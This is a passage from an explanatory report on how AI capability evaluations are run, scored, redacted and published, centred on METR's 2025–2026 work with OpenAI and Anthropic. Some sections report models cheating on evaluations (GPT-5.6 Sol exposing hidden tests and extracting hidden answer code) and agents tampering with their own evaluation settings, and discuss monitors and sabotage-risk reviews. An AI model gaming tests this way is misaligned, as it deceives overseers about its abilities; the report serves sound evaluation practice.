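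The formula can mislead when someone applies it to a success rate averaged over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate was 50%, and the formula predicts at least one success in six tries on 98% of the tasks. But more tries would not help on the third that it always failed, so the true figure could not be much above 67%. Evaluators can avoid this error by counting the tasks with at least one success, provided they keep the result of each run.

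METR launches six runs per task, about a thousand in all. In theory these take a day, but infrastructure breaks or tasks need fixing, and METR has to restart some runs. The process then takes at least one to two weeks, which is most or all of the ten business days METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. The evaluator should record each restart and the reason for it, because a team could otherwise repeat only the runs whose results it disliked.

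Many safety tests look for something that should never happen, such as a safeguard letting a dangerous request through. If evaluators see no failure in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. A hundred clean trials therefore still allow a failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, by the earlier formula, someone who tried ten times would have a 26% chance of getting through. Evaluators would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to one in a thousand, and a hundred rewordings of one request would not count as a hundred independent trials.

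### Grading the answers

A test's answer format can change how far apart two models appear. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares two ways of running the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and its o3 and older o1 models both scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used its recommended version, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped separating the two models, and a reader of OpenAI's figures would have thought that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

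Open-ended answers need a human grader or, increasingly, another language model acting as judge. The network recommends checking the judge against human grades on a representative sample. An evaluator should therefore keep the grading instructions, the judge's exact version and prompt, its verdict on each answer, and how often human graders agreed with it.

### Deciding which runs count

METR's 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on exclusions. The model cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had evaluated on the same scaffold. On some tasks, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

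| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

One reason to count these runs as failures is that the model did not solve the task as set. But it might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut, so counting a failure may understate its ability. Discarding the runs avoids that judgment, but it left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement, but it published all of them, which let readers see that the method of counting changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

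Evaluators can make this decision only if they notice the cheating. METR flags suspect runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before it finalises the scores. Automated detectors make mistakes, so METR has published MALT, a dataset of behaviours that threaten the integrity of evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has used it to test how reliably different monitors catch these behaviours.

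All of this depends on complete logs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides what a log should hold into inputs, execution and outcomes. The inputs include the instructions, the tools and the starting state of the test environment, and the execution covers the agent's reasoning, actions and errors. The paper identifies missing context as the most common obstacle to analysis. Evaluators should also read the logs before interpreting the score. For *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), UK AISI and its US counterpart ran a set of hacking challenges called Cybench and searched the logs for faults that would invalidate the results.

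### From a score to a verdict

A percentage alone doesn't show how much a score may be due to chance. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%, meaning the model could plausibly score in that range on other questions of the same kind, so another model that scored 87% might be no better.

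For nine successes in forty exercises, the same calculation gives an interval from about 12% to 38%. If the developer's safety framework set the danger threshold at 30%, the score of 22.5% would fall below it, but the test would not rule out a true rate above it. A confidence interval also doesn't account for the evaluators' own decisions. METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol had an upper bound of 40 hours, but both other ways of treating the cheating runs gave estimates well above that.

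Often there is no numerical threshold to compare a result with. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' safety frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds". Evaluators then have to judge from several kinds of evidence. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, because its own measurement was too uncertain. The conclusion may well be right, but a reader who saw "11.3 hours" beside it could easily assume that this figure supported it, so the record should state which evidence the conclusion was based on.

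The meaning of a test score depends on what it is compared with. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind compared the model's results on chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favored the model.

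### What STREAM asks for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and draws on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test addresses, the scores that would indicate or rule out a capability, a sample question |
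| Construction and grading | 9 | Number and format of questions, origin of the answer key, who or what graded, how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and resource limits |
| Performance | 3 | Suitable summary scores, uncertainty, number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Scores of human experts and how the evaluators recruited them, or another comparison |
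| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion and its evidence, what would have changed it, time allowed for interpretation, forecasts, disagreements |

A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of each criterion and one point for meeting the fuller version. For a test score, the minimum is a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval, and full credit also requires the number of runs. For full credit on thresholds, the report must give the score ranges that would count as reassuring or worrying and state whether the evaluators set them before or after the test. The timing matters because evaluators who had already seen the score could have chosen the ranges to fit it.

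Some of the criteria guard against mistakes that are hard to anticipate. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards on, whereas readers might assume that a model always scores higher with them off. They also cite evidence that language models used as judges favour answers from their own model family, so the report should name the judge.

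The information must appear in the report itself, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere. When a detail is too dangerous to print, the developer can show it to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report. Developers who hire outside evaluators should let the evaluators fill in the parts they know best, such as how they built the test.

STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, and its purpose is to let other experts find flaws in a test. A developer could run a badly flawed test and still earn full marks by describing it completely, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

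### How published reports measure up

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they tallied, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report for some test, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. None of the reports contained a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned its conclusions.

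Reports on individual tests met fewer criteria than those totals suggest. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's highest score for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The researchers picked these companies' reports because they were unusually detailed, but all three companies had published them before STREAM existed. The researchers had helped to write STREAM, though they showed the companies their assessments before finalising them. The scores are now well over a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already improving.

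In a broader survey, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) assembled about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one item from the minimum someone would need to rerun the test. That minimum was the temperature and output length limit and, for tests of agents, also the software, plan and limits. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for, and no benchmark had a link to a plan registered in advance.

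Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. In 180 cases where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same model on the same benchmark, developers supplied on average 0.0% of these settings and outsiders 16.6%. Such pairs are rare, because for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups, and the differences are hard to explain without the settings.

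These figures describe a collection drawn largely from leaderboards and automated converters, so some of the missing settings may exist in documents it did not capture. The share of results with an undisclosed setting also depends on the snapshot. It is 96.5% in the paper but 78% on the project's live website, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, which covers more results. Even at the lower figure, most published scores cannot be rerun from the information that accompanies them.

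### What the international guidance adds

STREAM mainly covers what a published report should show its readers. The international network's guidance, written for outside evaluators, covers the work behind the report. It recommends small trial runs before the full test, and complete logs of both the tested model and any model that judged it. Evaluators should store the logs with the model version, the company that served the model, all the settings, and the commit hash, a code that identifies the exact state of the evaluation software.

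Evaluators should also label each log as debugging, tuning or final testing. Without labels, a team could later describe an unwelcome final result as a debugging run. The network also treats preregistration as best practice, which means that evaluators write down the planned experiments, draft the report and get both approved before they start working with the model.

The network suggests that evaluators check for a faulty copy of a model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This will catch real faults, but evaluators who investigate only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. They can reduce the problem by recording every such check and what they changed afterwards.

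The guidance applies to automatically graded tests in which a model answers questions. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves to other documents tests of agents, attacks on safeguards and studies of how models tend to behave. Many of its practices carry over to agents, but the omission still matters because evidence about cyberattacks and automated research comes largely from agents working through long tasks. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further guidance with particular attention to agents. The network also leaves open which recommendations a small evaluator should put first when it lacks the resources to follow them all.

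### The report, the method and the raw files

An evaluator needs to keep three records, because no single document can serve the public, a team that wants to repeat the test, and someone checking the arithmetic.

The public report gives the result, its uncertainty, the evaluators' interpretation and the main limitations. The Canadian institute adds the purpose of the test and any conflict of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer. A fairly short report can still be precise. In one evaluation, for example, SecureBio named the checkpoint it tested, the reasoning setting and the answer formats.

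The full method description should let another competent team repeat the test. It contains the plan, the code, the prompts, the grading instructions, the abandoned configurations and the rule for excluding runs. Evaluators can publish much of this. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put its methods in appendices to its public assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. But publishing a working method for defeating safeguards would help attackers, and test questions lose their value once developers can train on them. The Canadian institute therefore suggests giving sensitive details only to governments and other trusted bodies, and sending developers the specific weaknesses they need to repair. The evaluator still has to keep the complete description, because a redacted public version can't replace it.

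The raw files are the transcripts of every run, the individual grades, and any changes human reviewers made to those grades. An auditor needs these to recompute the score. They also make it easier for evaluators to correct their own mistakes. METR publishes the data and analysis code behind its time horizons, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical error in how it had calculated them. Correcting that kind of error requires no new tests as long as the evaluator has kept the old results.

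In 2026, AI agents interfered with the settings of their own evaluations, so evaluators must keep these records where the tested system cannot change them.

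## How findings reach the public: review, redaction and summary by the developer

An outside evaluator usually cannot publish a finished draft at once. The draft draws on information the developer shared in confidence, so the developer's staff read it first. The developer may then describe the results in its own words in a system card. A finding can lose its most important qualification during this process, even if nobody writes a false sentence.

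### From the draft to the system card

The developer normally begins by checking the outside report for factual errors. Outsiders sometimes misname a checkpoint or misunderstand how a monitoring tool works, and the developer may be the only one able to notice. Outsiders also correct developers. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked whether training had put pressure on Claude's chain of thought, which can make it less informative. Anthropic first said the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its risk report.

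Both sides then carry out a security review, looking for details that would help an attacker or expose an unreleased product. Evaluators have their own rules for handling such details. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

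The developer then proposes redactions, sometimes with replacement text, and the two sides negotiate over wording. Suppose the evaluators in the hacking example write that the model solved nine of forty exercises within two hours each, and that they expect it would solve more given more time. The developer objects that the prediction is speculation. The objection may be fair, but if the evaluators drop the prediction, the public loses the warning even though every number in the report stays the same.

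Most people will read only the developer's system card, which may reduce several pages by the evaluators to a sentence or two. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) points out that a test result becomes consequential when such a document translates it into a claim about what the model can do, how well the safeguards work or whether the company may release it. The evaluators measured something narrower than the claim, and someone else chose the words that connect the two.

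### Comment, edit, redact, block

A developer may hold any of four powers over an evaluator's text, and "independently evaluated" means something different under each.

A developer with the power to *comment* can point out errors and dispute findings, but the evaluators decide what to change. This does little harm to their independence as long as they are free to ignore the comments. Ignoring them is harder when the developer also decides whether to work with the evaluators again.

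When the developer can edit the text, the published version becomes a joint statement. The evaluators may still have final sign-off, in which case the developer cannot force them to endorse a sentence they reject, but it can bargain with them. Evaluators who want their main finding published promptly may accept softer wording elsewhere in the text.

A developer that *redacts* a report removes information but leaves the evaluators' conclusions in their own words. Outsiders then have to rely on the evaluators' judgment because they can't check it against the evidence. Redaction can also make a conclusion vaguer without changing its wording. If a report calls an increase in some ability "large" but the figure is redacted, one reader may imagine 20 per cent and another a tripling.

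The developer's power to block publication does the most damage, because outsiders never see what was blocked. If evaluators write ten reviews and the developer blocks the three most critical, the public will have a false picture even if the other seven are accurate. A veto matters even when the developer never uses it, because evaluators know about it as they write.

The usual labels do not distinguish these cases. In its list of publications, METR calls its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 "independent" and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports "external", but neither word indicates which powers the developer had. Readers have to look for that in the note on terms that now opens many METR reports. The terms have varied a good deal, sometimes within a few weeks.

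### The terms METR worked under, 2025 to 2026

In August 2025 Anthropic sent METR a draft of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR was bound by a non-disclosure agreement, so Anthropic reviewed METR's response before publication. METR describes an informal understanding that this review was meant to prevent leaks, not to approve conclusions about risk. Anthropic made no changes to the response and agreed to link to it, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review process. If Anthropic had disliked the result, however, the informal understanding would have protected METR less than a written right would have.

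Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what the company planned to remove from its own risk report. METR had both versions and considered four things:

- how much the redactions covered
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's public reasons for them
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether any of them was *material*, meaning that the hidden content mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

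The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, and METR confirmed this, which gave the public some assurance that nothing else had been removed without notice.

METR found the redactions justified on balance but asked Anthropic to disclose more on one point. The case for low risk depended partly on Opus 4 not being dramatically more capable than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic had redacted how it established this. In response, the final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in *effective compute*, a measure of training effort that also accounts for better algorithms. METR considered this estimate and some details about Opus 4.1 the only redacted content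 that was material to its assessment. METR also wrote that it could not directly verify the estimate, so the public has to trust METR's interpretation of a figure that METR had to accept from Anthropic.

A review's findings can change a lot between draft and publication for good reasons. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report. The published version lists 3 and 9, because Anthropic had since improved its report by addressing many of METR's objections. METR gave the earlier counts in a footnote. Without them, outsiders could not have known how much the first draft of Anthropic's report needed correcting.

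For the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR first wrote a private report for each of the four participating companies. Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft one week before publication as a courtesy. METR made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information. METR considered this process a meaningful improvement on having to submit certain reports for approval.

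METR also disclosed weaknesses in the process. Any company could leave silently at any time before it approved the use of its information. Companies could redact or anonymise non-public facts about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only where it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting details that supported its key claims were removed without a note. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies had influenced the design of the process and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

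Leaving out a claim one cannot defend is ordinary good practice. Letting a developer withdraw without public disclosure is more troubling, because the developer can then keep its own evidence from being published. If a fifth developer had joined the pilot, read a damning private report and withdrawn, the published report could have looked the same. METR stands by its conclusions, but it wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

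By the autumn, the terms of developer review were changing from one publication to the next. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1, it noted that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After feedback from the company, METR made minor changes to wording, clarity and methodology but kept its conclusions.

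Those three had begun their work before Anthropic announced new arrangements for outside evaluators on 15 October, and they expected later projects to have different terms. Boero reports that under the new arrangements Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic could instead redact non-public information. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed. METR had set out this policy on 14 October.

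| Published text | What the developer could do | What METR disclosed about its use |
|---|---|---|
| METR, sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text for leaks before publication | Anthropic changed nothing |
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Redact its own non-public information, comment on a draft, or leave silently | Only redactions highly relevant to the conclusions |
| METR, Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | Review and edit before METR signed off | That Anthropic held this power |
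| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Redact any part, or block publication | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
| METR, automated R&D, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | All redactions important to the conclusions |

Most of these documents concern one evaluator and one developer, and both have been unusually open about their terms. When an evaluator publishes no note on its terms, readers can't tell from the phrase "independently evaluated" which row of the table applies.

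### The dispute over redaction

Some reasons for redaction are hard to dispute. A report that explains step by step how evaluators defeated a safeguard would also show attackers how to do it, and attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, others systematically probed its publicly accessible systems and tried, without success, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Such incidents give evaluators good reason to guard their files closely and leave technical details out of published reports, but they don't justify removing a report's conclusions.

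Evaluators who investigate how people use a model may read customers' private conversations or source code, which they should not publish. They seldom need to, because they can usually describe what the model did without identifying the customer.

Trade secrets cause most of the trouble. Anthropic gives information about computing power and training as examples of what it cannot share, but this information is also evidence about risk because it helps experts judge how fast a company's models are improving. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites an unnamed person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, who described the same overlap and said it can lead to arguments and redactions.

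A developer can also present secrecy about its methods as a safety measure. On 27 November 2026 the chair of a UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions in METR's assessment of its AI research. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the missing information was commercially sensitive and "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious argument against publication for anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast, but a weaker one against letting a parliamentary committee read the information in confidence. White declined to give the committee either the unredacted report or the omitted information. She accepted that withholding the information makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

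Critics objected to redaction from the start. Amodei's proposal of 12 September let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

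Chiodo's objection goes too far if he means every redaction, since few people would want a report to include a working attack. Edwards's objection is harder to answer. In effect, Amodei answers it with the limit he wrote into the proposal, which bars Anthropic from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But this limit restricts the company's reasons for redacting, which outsiders cannot observe. An unfavourable finding may well also rest on proprietary facts, and a manager could remove those facts in good faith, for a permitted reason, and leave the finding without support.

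Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence", but there was some doubt about whether the companies would keep to this principle. On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that embedded staff might take secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Reuters added that the talks had changed quickly, and Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR two days later, so the report may describe bargaining positions that Anthropic had already given up. A week after that announcement, the law professor Aswad (2026), in *Frontier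 AI and Independent Evaluations*, was still asking whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

METR's October policy is a better answer to Edwards than Amodei's limit because it does not depend on knowing why Anthropic redacted a passage. Whatever the reason, METR can tell the public that a conclusion depended on the missing text, and a company that abused its right to redact would accumulate such notes. The policy still has two gaps. METR decides which redactions are significant, and in May it did not comment on the removal of supporting details. The notes also show outsiders where evidence is missing but do not help them judge whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

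This second gap matters more the less experts agree on the methods. Investors accept an accountant's opinion without seeing every invoice because accountants broadly agree on how to check invoices. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nothing comparable exists for the risk of losing control of AI, because the science is in its infancy, there are no settled ways to measure whether a system would undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that someone could verify. She concludes that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on "opaque judgment". If she is right, redaction makes the individual report harder to check and also prevents other researchers from finding out whether the evaluators' method of reasoning was sound.

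### How a finding changes its meaning

A published report can make a limited test seem broader than it was. Anthropic documented one such case in its own *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, which it published on 7 April and amended three days later. The amendments clarified that a red-team exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, had covered one key component of the company's monitoring system, not the whole. They also clarified that certain passages about risk referred only to failures similar to those already identified in the model, not to all future alignment risks. Before the amendments, a reader could have concluded that the entire monitoring system had withstood the exercise.

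**"No evidence found" becomes "safe".** Documented cases of a developer turning an outside evaluator's "we found no evidence" into "safe" are hard to find, but companies have come close to this in describing their own tests. Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 4 "remained below the thresholds of concern" for certain abilities related to biological weapons. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Anthropic published various scores but did not explain how it reached that conclusion from them. The company repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 lacked dangerous abilities.

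Part of the sabotage report's argument was that Anthropic had not found any concerning incidents. Such a finding is more reassuring the more thorough the search was, but a short summary is likely to leave out how the search was done. To make such arguments more convincing, METR recommended putting more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers.

A developer's public summary can leave out the uncertainty in the original analysis. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's best guess was slightly under two. Anthropic suspected that this guess was too high, but still considered it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. The public report matched the best guess but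 presented it as settled, although even a slight underestimate would have made the claim false. Anthropic was summarising its own analysis, but evaluators' findings run the same risk when they reach the public only through a system card.

Readers can mistake an outsider's involvement for approval. Some people took METR's 2023 pilots for audits, a misunderstanding that METR corrected in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 could truthfully have been described as "reviewed by METR", but anyone who took that to mean approval would have been badly misled. Anthropic argued in the report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, as it explained in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

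A developer's summary can also make risks sound worse than the full analysis does. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 originally described alignment risk as "low" in the executive summary and "very low" in the body. Anthropic corrected the summary on 25 June. No company would make an error like that on purpose, which suggests that careless summarising causes at least some of the differences between summaries and full analyses. But a developer has more reason to notice mistakes that make it look bad, so the mistakes left uncorrected may still tend to favour it.

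### The minimum record

When Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators in September 2026, it acknowledged that no standards existed for how they should report their findings. Three documents would give outsiders most of what they need without anyone having to reveal a secret.

The evaluators should first publish their signed and dated text themselves, complete apart from the redactions, with a list of the powers the developer held, including those it did not use. A system card can then quote or link to it. If the developer prefers to paraphrase, the evaluators should state whether they accept the paraphrase.

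The second document is a log of the changes between the evaluators' first complete draft and the published version, sorted into factual corrections, security, confidentiality, wording, and changes to a conclusion. Each entry should record who asked for the change and whether the evaluators agreed with it. The public version could give only totals, such as eleven factual corrections, four deletions for security and no changed conclusions. Anthropic already keeps public changelogs for its system cards and risk reports, and it can be usefully blunt in them. In the entry of 25 June, the company also admits that it had described a grading change that it had not yet applied to the runs behind its published scores. But those logs begin on the day of publication, after a developer has exercised its powers over an evaluator's text.

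The last item is a statement of what the developer withheld and why. It should mark each gap where it occurs, as Anthropic did in 2025, and give the category of the missing information, the reason for removing it, and whether a conclusion depends on it. The statement should also at least mention evaluations that a developer blocked or left partway through, because otherwise the most serious omissions would go unrecorded. The evaluators should keep the unredacted text with the full log so that an auditor can later compare the stated reasons with what the developer removed.

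## A full example: METR's assessment of Anthropic, August to November 2026

Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and METR gave different accounts of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic made one claim about this in public and a more tentative one in private. METR read both, estimated the speedup from Anthropic's internal data, and published its estimate and a review of the public claim on 5 November.

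The answer bears on a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet it. One is to build a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to observe, or expect, that a year of work brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate.

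For that baseline, Anthropic has to compare its pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that had only hired more people or bought more chips would not qualify. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

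Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the pace of progress, because an engineer who writes code in half the time may still have to wait for a training run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer by the second quarter of 2026, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. In October, according to Brinsa, staff who voted with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

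### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR had reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on this subject once before. In its February risk report, Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its models. METR (2026) objected in May that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests. It asked Anthropic to report indicators that would give earlier warning.

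The new assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic had invited the researchers in and that METR relies on donations.

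METR called the access unprecedented. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it covered: measurements from several stages of training, the computing power each used, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa writes that it still gave METR more than METR had expected.

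One of the most useful items was the date on which each model became available to most employees. With these dates, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Anthropic had at least one such model that summer, which anyone tracking the company's progress by its launches would have missed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal system that appeared more powerful than the company's best public model and that Anthropic did not intend to release.

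METR did not request or receive permission to try the unreleased models. It chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but it analysed scores from tests that Anthropic had run. If Anthropic had run some of those tests carelessly, or shared a flattering selection of the scores, METR would have had few ways to notice beyond asking Anthropic's staff.

### The index behind the estimate

To compare models from different years, METR needed a measure that still works after old tests become too easy. It used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the index to combine many benchmarks into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

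The index uses *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In a standard version, a model with capability *θ* has an expected score of 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))) on a test of difficulty *b*, where *a* reflects how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1 and the model's capability equals the test's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. One more unit of capability raises it to 73%, and another unit to 88%. The second unit adds fewer percentage points than the first, so progress measured by raw scores appears to slow as a test becomes easy. Because the method places every test on one scale, a model doesn't have to take all of them.

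Anthropic looks for acceleration by plotting these scores against time and fitting a trend made of two straight lines. The speed-up is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year and then by 19 points a year, the speed-up would be 1.9.

That is the ratio METR found when it compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 to October 2025. Other ways of doing the analysis gave quite different answers, as Bot Mutiny reports:

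| What METR estimated | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Growth in AECI under alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Growth with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval makes the main result look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If analysts assume the hardest tasks are far harder than the rest, a model that begins to solve them appears to be a large advance, but if they assume smaller gaps, the same results can look like steady growth. METR said that most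 of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone cannot rule out an acceleration of only 10 per cent.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them hides some of Anthropic's real acceleration. The choice of starting period raises a similar doubt, because Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 and almost any recovery would look fast by comparison.

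The best argument on the other side comes from the unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models makes that argument hard to maintain, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9. He also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the researchers' expectations biased the result.

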